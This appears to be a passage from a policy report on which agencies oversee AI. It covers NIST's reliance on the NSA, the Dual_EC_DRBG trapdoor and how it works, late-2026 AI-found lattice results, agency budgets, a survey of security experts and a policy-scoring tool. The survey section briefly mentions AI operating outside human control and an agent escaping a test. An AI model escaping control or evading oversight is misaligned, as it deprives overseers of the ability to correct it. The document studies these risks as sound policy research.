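CAISI has a milder version of the AEC's conflict, because it tests American companies' models and also defends those companies against foreign rules. Unlike the AEC, which could approve an unsafe reactor, CAISI has no licensing power, so at worst it can fail to warn about an unsafe model.

Britain's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave atomic energy work to the Ministry of Supply, which had a civilian minister but mainly equipped the armed forces. A civilian authority took over the work, including weapons, in 1954. The weapons work moved to the Ministry of Defence in 1973.

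In France, Charles de Gaulle founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique in October 1945 and attached it to the head of government. Its first scientific leader, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist, and the government dismissed him in 1950 after he declared that communist scientists would never help make war on the Soviet Union. The commissariat began secret weapons work in the mid-1950s and still designs French warheads.

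All three countries had tested a bomb by 1960, whether their atomic body was an independent commission, a supply ministry or an office under the head of government. The type of body seems to have affected who did the work more than whether the work went ahead.

### Who writes the rules for civilian computers

The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, wrote the standards that protected the government's unclassified data. It had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA, which both makes and breaks codes, and had depended on the NSA's help since the 1970s, when it adopted the first federal encryption standard.

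In September 1984 President Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government computers and telecommunications. It covered both classified and "sensitive, but unclassified" information. In 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, defined sensitive information so broadly that it could include economic and agricultural data. Government officials also visited commercial database companies to ask who used their databases. Librarians, businesses and members of Congress objected, and the White House withdrew Poindexter's definition in March 1987.

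Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. It made the standards agency responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified information on federal computers, and excluded classified and most military systems. The act required the agency to use the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate", which let its civilian officials decide when they needed it.

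The two agencies undid part of this themselves. In March 1989 their heads signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a working group with three members from each agency. The group had to review new security techniques for sensitive federal data before NIST made them public, to ensure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could refer it to the secretaries of commerce and defence, and it could then go to the president. NIST could not act on the disputed matter in the meantime.

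The Military Liaison Committee had a similar route to the president, but the 1946 Act did not stop the AEC from acting before he answered. In that respect, the NSA negotiated better terms than Congress had given the Army and Navy. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that the agreement appeared to give the NSA much more authority than Congress had intended in the Computer Security Act.

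NIST had good reason to sign, since it had a legal duty to write standards and too few people to do it alone. The digital signature standard it proposed in 1991 used an algorithm from the NSA. In 1994 it approved the encryption method of the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for secure telephones. The design let the government hold a copy of each chip's key, and very few people bought the phones.

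NIST improved the process for its next encryption standard by opening an international contest in 1997, in which cryptographers publicly tried to break one another's entries. Two Belgians designed the winner, now called AES. The contest let NIST draw on far more experts than it could have employed.

### The flawed random number generator

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In June 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. It was odd that anyone wanted this method, because it was much slower than the other three.

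The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. On such a curve it is easy to multiply a point by a number, but practically impossible to look at the result and work out which number it was. The generator works in three steps:

1. It starts with a secret number, *s*.
2. It multiplies Q by *s* and releases most of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate as its random output.
3. It multiplies P by *s* and uses the horizontal coordinate of that point as its next secret number.

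Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. They can take one output and try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for its missing part, which gives a short list of candidates for the point *s*Q. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which reveals the generator's next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator produces from that point on and often decrypt the messages it protects. Anyone else would have to find *d* to do the same.

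In 2004, a NIST cryptographer asked an industry colleague working on the draft where Q had come from. The colleague replied, in emails that NIST later released, that Q was in essence a public key. He added that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it more openly and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly, but NIST still approved the method.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how such a trapdoor would work. They accused nobody, because they could not tell whether anyone had *d*. NIST left the method in the standard for years afterwards. RSA Security had already made it the default in a software package for developers, and Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract to do so. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

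In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had written the standard and eventually become its sole editor, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the method, and it withdrew the method the following year. Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence of a deliberate trapdoor is still circumstantial, though strong. In 2015 the NSA's research director said it was regrettable that the agency had not dropped its support for the method after 2007.

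Later that year the equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with the software in its firewalls. Outside researchers found that the intruders had replaced the firewalls' version of Q with another point. Changing this one constant let the intruders listen in the same way the design's author could.

NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review how it wrote cryptographic standards, and the committee brought in seven experts, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. In July 2014 the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly, hold contests where possible and clarify its relationship with the NSA. The committee said NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but needed enough expertise to assess it and reject it when necessary.

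NIST's work on post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve, was consistent with the recommendations. NIST opened another international contest in 2016 and published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The NSA now tells the owners of classified and military systems to use two of them, so here the intelligence agency relies on the civilian agency's process.

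### The AI discoveries of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's three standards depend on problems about lattices with a special structure. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. Its running time grows only quasi-polynomially with problem size, much more slowly than that of earlier methods.

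However, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that the new attack would take more computation than existing ones at the sizes the standards use, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, as saying that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far fewer than the attack needs.

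Two days later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA warned that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the three agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The NSA (2026) sounded more alarmed in its own announcement that day. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Operators should isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

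Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had never approved for these systems. Some of these methods are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken them, and it left the lattice-based standards unchanged. It was not clear that day whether the agencies' warning referred to Anthropic's research, though the NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural.

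NIST did not sign the joint statement and issued its own on December 3. NIST (2026) had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods but gave no dates. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), a NIST report, had been published only weeks earlier, in October. Under existing federal deadlines, agencies must protect the keys of their most important systems with post-quantum methods by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures by the end of 2031.

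The two agencies' positions are compatible, and NIST's absence from the joint statement may reflect only its role, since it writes standards and does not defend networks. But outsiders can't check all the statements equally well. Anthropic showed its results to the review group and the government before publishing them, and anyone can now read them. The public must rely on three government bodies for information about any discoveries the companies have not published, and those bodies consulted the companies in making their joint assessment.

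Hours before Anthropic published its papers, two House Democrats requested a classified briefing with NIST, Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA and the intelligence director's office, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Such a briefing would help NIST only if it had enough experts to judge what it heard. A NIST official told CyberScoop that its cryptography programme had made recent progress despite losing staff, although the 2014 reviewers had recommended adding staff.

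### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Dual_EC_DRBG is the clearest evidence that an intelligence agency can dominate even when a civilian agency has formal control. NIST had the legal power to refuse the method, and one of its own staff had asked the right question, but it deferred to the agency with more experts. The atomic case is weaker evidence. The AEC had the bomb designers but still lost custody of the weapons, because presidents wanted them ready for use and later commissioners stopped objecting.

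Ownership also limits the atomic comparison. The 1946 Act made the AEC the only legal owner of plants that could make enough material for a bomb. It also made all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country the AEC's property, with compensation for previous owners. No American law has done this to AI models or data centres. A president has no stockpile of models held by a civilian agency to hand over, so the armed forces have to buy their models from companies, and a company can refuse their terms, as Anthropic did.

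Nuclear power after 1954 is a closer match to AI, because private companies own the reactors and a public body licenses them. Its history suggests that a government that wants both a strong AI industry and strict safety checks should give the two jobs to separate agencies. But a company can serve a model to users in other countries or publish it for anyone to copy, whereas a reactor stays where it was built.

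The government also employs a smaller share of the experts than it did in 1946, when it employed or paid nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb. AI companies now employ many of the people who best understand frontier models, and in December 2026 companies told the NSA about weaknesses in cryptography, the agency's own field. A civilian tester and an intelligence agency could both come to depend on developers. If so, moving legal power from one to the other would not make either better able to check what a developer tells it.

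NIST reduced its dependence on the NSA by inviting outside cryptographers to examine its work, but CAISI would find this harder to do. Shumow and Ferguson could show the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method and they needed only mathematics to check it. Someone who doubts a claim about an unreleased model needs access to the model, which the developer can refuse and the White House can discourage. CAISI could still publish its methods for outsiders to criticise, except for the June order's classified benchmark.

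## Budgets, staff and policy documents compared

Budgets and staff numbers are an unreliable basis for ranking agencies by influence, though they are the easiest signs of it to count. The figures that governments publish give a fairly good picture of the testing bodies but a poor one of the security agencies. They also combine the cost of making policy with the much larger cost of buying computers.

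### What the testing bodies cost

The American testing centre, CAISSI, has $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which roughly fits the institute's £66 million a year. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, but The Straits Times' report of the announcement does not give the number of years this covers. The money would raise the institute's budget to £96 million a year if spread over four years, nearly 12 times CAISSI's, or to £186 million if spent in a single year, more than 22 times CAISSI's.

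The United States, which has most of the frontier developers, therefore spends far less on its testing centre than Britain does. But Britain's larger budget did not protect its access to the models when the White House intervened in September, and CAISSI's small budget does not seem to have reduced its access in the same way.

The EU's AI Office is harder to compare with these two. It promotes the use of AI as well as supervising developers, so only some of its spending goes to similar work. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the Office in 2024, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators.

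### The Pentagon's AI request

The Department of War asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) has three lines with "artificial intelligence" in their names. The largest is $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mostly computing power that the government would own. The others are $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for projects meant to speed up the department's use of AI. The three total $48.9 billion, or 4,890 times CAISI's budget.

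The ratio changes a great deal with what one counts as AI:

| What is counted | 2027 request | Multiple of CAISSI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Projects to speed up the use of AI | $0.5 billion | 50 |
| All three lines named AI | $48.9 billion | 4,890 |
| AI and joint command systems | $58.5 billion | 5,850 |
| The three AI lines plus the main drone programme | $102.5 billion | 10,250 |

The $58.5 billion figure comes from *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It includes the same $46 billion and $6.8 billion for building AI into the department's equipment and daily work. According to MeriTalk, the money also goes toward the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find targets, and a network that coordinates strikes.

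The drone programme is a separate line, although $4.5 billion of it would pay for software and other work that lets unmanned systems operate together, which most people would call AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists a further $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems and more than $20 billion for cyber capabilities. Including parts of those sums would also increase the ratio.

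These ratios do not measure influence over policy. About 94 per cent of the money in the three AI lines would go on infrastructure, including regional computing centres in the United States and abroad and container-sized units for troops in the field. The people who run these centres do not decide whether a developer may release a model to the public. The smallest line also pays for uses of AI, such as in cyber operations, intelligence reports and equipment maintenance.

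The timing doesn't fit either. The infrastructure line had no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The NSA gained its role in testing and CAISSI had to stop publishing its assessments in June 2026, months before the Pentagon could have spent any of the new money. The $48.9 billion was also only a request, which Congress would have to approve separately from the annual defence spending bills.

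The spending could still give the Pentagon more influence later. The planned infrastructure includes a "strategic training core", which suggests that the Pentagon wants to train models as well as run them. If it could do both on its own computers, it would depend less on companies like Anthropic and could be less patient the next time a developer refused its terms.

### European and Chinese figures

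British defence spending on AI likewise goes to military systems. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons, at least 15 times what the AI Security Institute gets in a year. The review also set aside at least ten per cent of the equipment budget for new technologies, a category that includes drones and lasers as well as AI.

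The European Defence Fund has between €7 billion and €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. It pays for joint research and development on many kinds of military equipment, only some of which uses AI. It has no authority over the developers that the AI Office supervises.

The best-known public estimate of China's military spending on AI is now old, dating from 2021. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. They used procurement contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies had published in 2020. The estimate excludes secret contracts and the cost of the PLA's own researchers.

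The Pentagon's $48.9 billion is about 30 times the $1.6 billion figure for China, but this ratio doesn't show how much more America spends on military AI. The American figure is a request for 2027, mostly for data centres, while the Chinese one is an estimate from published purchases made seven years earlier. The Chinese contracts are more useful for showing what the army wants. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer review of Chinese procurement documents that found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites.

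Civilian budgets are not much clearer. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) compares how 12 European governments, including Israel's, have prepared for AI. EUROSAI is the association of Europe's national audit offices. Each participating office examined its own government between May 2024 and December 2025, using a shared set of more than 92 questions on nine topics. The United States, Britain and China did not take part.

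Five of the 11 countries that answered the question had a clearly defined AI budget. In the other six, AI spending was scattered among digital programmes, ministries' ordinary budgets and EU funds, so auditors could not easily tell how much the government spent on AI, let alone which ministry controlled most of it.

Five offices gave some breakdown of the spending. Computing tended to get the largest share, as it did at the Pentagon. One country directed 49 per cent of its AI money to high-performance computing, and another classed 83 per cent as indirect support linked to it. A large AI budget, civilian or military, is therefore mostly evidence that a government is buying computers. Regulation and governance, when listed at all, usually got a small share.

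### People who can test a model

A fairer comparison would count the people who evaluate frontier models. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its £66 million budget is less than £660,000 for each of them, so a large part of it presumably goes on computing, research grants and other staff.

CAISSI's budget puts a rough ceiling on its staff. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, and the centre spent nothing on computing, $10 million would pay for 40 people. The money would go further if other agencies lent staff or developers let the centre use their models for free. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and reports that people have been leaving. Britain's lead in staff is still large, perhaps two or three to one, but much smaller than its lead in budget.

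The equivalent numbers for the intelligence agencies are secret. The American government publishes yearly totals for intelligence spending but not the NSA's share, and Britain publishes a combined figure for its three main intelligence agencies. Neither government says how many intelligence staff test frontier models. The Pentagon has published a figure of $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" but has not explained what the term covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the money would pay for testing.

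Even a complete headcount would not show the staff's abilities or authority. Only three people carried out the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, and the National Cyber Director's small office reportedly wrote much of the June order.

Skilled people also seem to be scarcer than money. Every country in EUROSAI's audit reported a shortage of AI experts, and 11 of the 12 named a lack of skilled staff as a barrier to using AI in government, while eight named money. Bodies that can pay well or offer unusually interesting work therefore have some advantage, which may help explain why Britain's institute could recruit from the leading companies.

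### Which ministries lead national AI strategies

The audit also counted the bodies that lead national work on AI in the public sector. Among the 11 countries that answered, the lead was:

- a digital government authority in four
- a committee of ministries or a similar body in three
- a regional development authority in two
- an economy authority in one
- a national AI coordinator in one.

None gave the lead to a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. This fits the pattern in the seven countries compared earlier.

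Defence ministries helped carry out the strategy in five of the 12 countries but led in none. Innovation ministries also took part in five, economy and education ministries in six each, and interior ministries in one.

These counts provide little evidence about catastrophic-risk policy, because the strategies are mainly about using AI in government and the economy. The body that leads on AI tutors for schools may have no role in testing models for hacking skills. France, which took part in the audit, has a testing institute that answers partly to a defence secretariat, and a count of strategy leaders could easily leave that out.

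Counting participants also gives a defence ministry that sends a junior official to two meetings the same weight as one that can block a proposal. It also leaves out officials' backgrounds. For example, a reserve brigadier general runs Israel's AI directorate.

Counting oversight bodies has a similar problem, because some of them may do very little. Every country told the auditors that it had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published any guidelines.

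### How American security professionals see the risk

If officials' views depend on where they work, as Allison's model implies, security officials should worry mostly about foreign enemies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and the Forecasting Research Institute partly tested this. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, they surveyed 111 national security specialists, out of 350 the think tank had invited.

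About 87 per cent of the respondents had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47 per cent had worked at the Pentagon, 21 per cent in the intelligence agencies and 9 per cent at the Commerce Department. Some had worked at more than one of these.

As the model would predict, respondents worried most about misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, which 72 per cent ranked among the three greatest threats that AI poses to American security. But 39 per cent included the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI systems, and 87 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years.

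The median estimate for that last question was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, probably because respondents imagined different things, from an agent escaping a test to a permanent loss of control. Answers to the question about catastrophe were lower. About a quarter of respondents gave at least a ten per cent chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

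The survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked, so respondents were worried about losing control of AI before the most famous example became public. This is some evidence that handing AI policy to security agencies would not necessarily narrow it to hacking and espionage.

Their views on specific limits also differed from the Pentagon's contract policy. Fifty-six per cent wanted a ban on AI systems killing without human authorisation, and 52 per cent wanted a ban on using AI in mass surveillance. These bans closely resemble the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop.

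Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity specialists, answered the survey's question on regulation. Of these, 93 per cent favoured some regulatory standard for AI's cyber risks, though they disagreed about its form.

Respondents also doubted the government's own skills. In written answers, many described a shortage of technical experts and a dependence on companies that officials could not check. Some complained that the government had no independent way to test AI systems. About three-quarters of respondents rated testing as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk (both 74 and 79 per cent appear in the paper), a larger share than for any other measure. This result supports better funding for a tester, but the survey's policy findings do not show which agency respondents would put in charge.

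The survey is weak evidence about agencies. The think tank found respondents through its own contacts and people they suggested, so those who already took AI risk seriously were probably more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, supported the project. The survey had no matching group of civilian officials, so the results cannot show that security officials think differently from them. Many respondents had also left government, so their confidential answers may not match their former agencies' positions. For example, a retired general may fear losing control of AI while his former command asks for faster deployment.

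### Scoring policy documents by theme

Policy documents might show whose definition of the risk has prevailed. Carvão, Adler and colleagues built a tool that scores AI policies on five themes: national security, safety and security, competition, civil and human rights, and industrial policy (*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026). They interviewed 24 experts, developed the tool on 91 laws and other documents, nearly all American, and then tried it on 883 more documents from American federal, state and local government.

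The scoring works in four steps:

1. Each theme has a list of weighted topics. For national security, military uses and critical infrastructure count for 20 per cent each. Export controls, foreign influence and espionage, cyber defence, and coordination between agencies and allies count for 15 per cent each.
2. The tool cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words.
3. A language model turns every passage and every topic description into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool compares a passage *p* with a topic *t* by calculating *p*·*t* / (|*p*||*t*|), the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The closer they are in meaning, the closer this should be to 1.
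4. The best-matching passage sets the document's score for each topic, and the weighted topics give a score out of 100 for the theme.

The 20 documents that Carvão and colleagues had chosen as models of safety policy scored an average of 54.7 for national security and 53.3 for safety. They conclude that the two subjects really do overlap in law, mainly because cybersecurity belongs to both. Their tool separates the subjects by the source of the danger. An attack by a foreign state counts towards national security, while a weakness that a company should have found in testing counts towards safety. A law about AI models that can hack could easily match both descriptions.

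The difference of 1.4 points is too small to show that national security dominates safety policy. Most scores for individual topics fell between 40 and 65, partly because this kind of language model tends to rate documents on a similar subject as fairly alike. Commercial chatbots applying the same criteria gave much more uneven scores. On the AI section of an American defence bill, for instance, the tool gave every theme at least 49 points, while a DeepSeek model gave national security 38.75 and both competition and civil rights zero. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the tool rather than the laws.

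The EU's AI Act scored 52.89 for national security, close to the average for the safety documents, even though it exempts that subject. The tool measures whether a text discusses a subject, and the researchers warn that it cannot tell whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something. "This law covers military AI" and "this law does not cover military AI" would probably get similar scores. Because a topic's score comes from the highest-scoring passage, one long exemption could raise it by itself.

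The tool and two commercial models broadly agreed about which documents in the larger set of 883 were mainly about competition, civil rights or industrial policy. They disagreed most about whether a document belonged under safety or national security, which is the distinction that matters for measuring securitisation.

The method would be more useful for following one document through its drafts. For example, it might show whether the language in successive versions of China's AI safety framework was moving towards state security or towards loss of control. It could not show who had asked for the change or whether companies obeyed the framework.

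The tool also needs a published text, so it cannot score the White House's testing framework, which is still unpublished. One anonymous national security expert urged the researchers to drop national security as a theme, partly because so much of the policy is secret. The larger collection leaves out companies' own policies, so a decision like Anthropic's to restrict Mythos would not appear in it.
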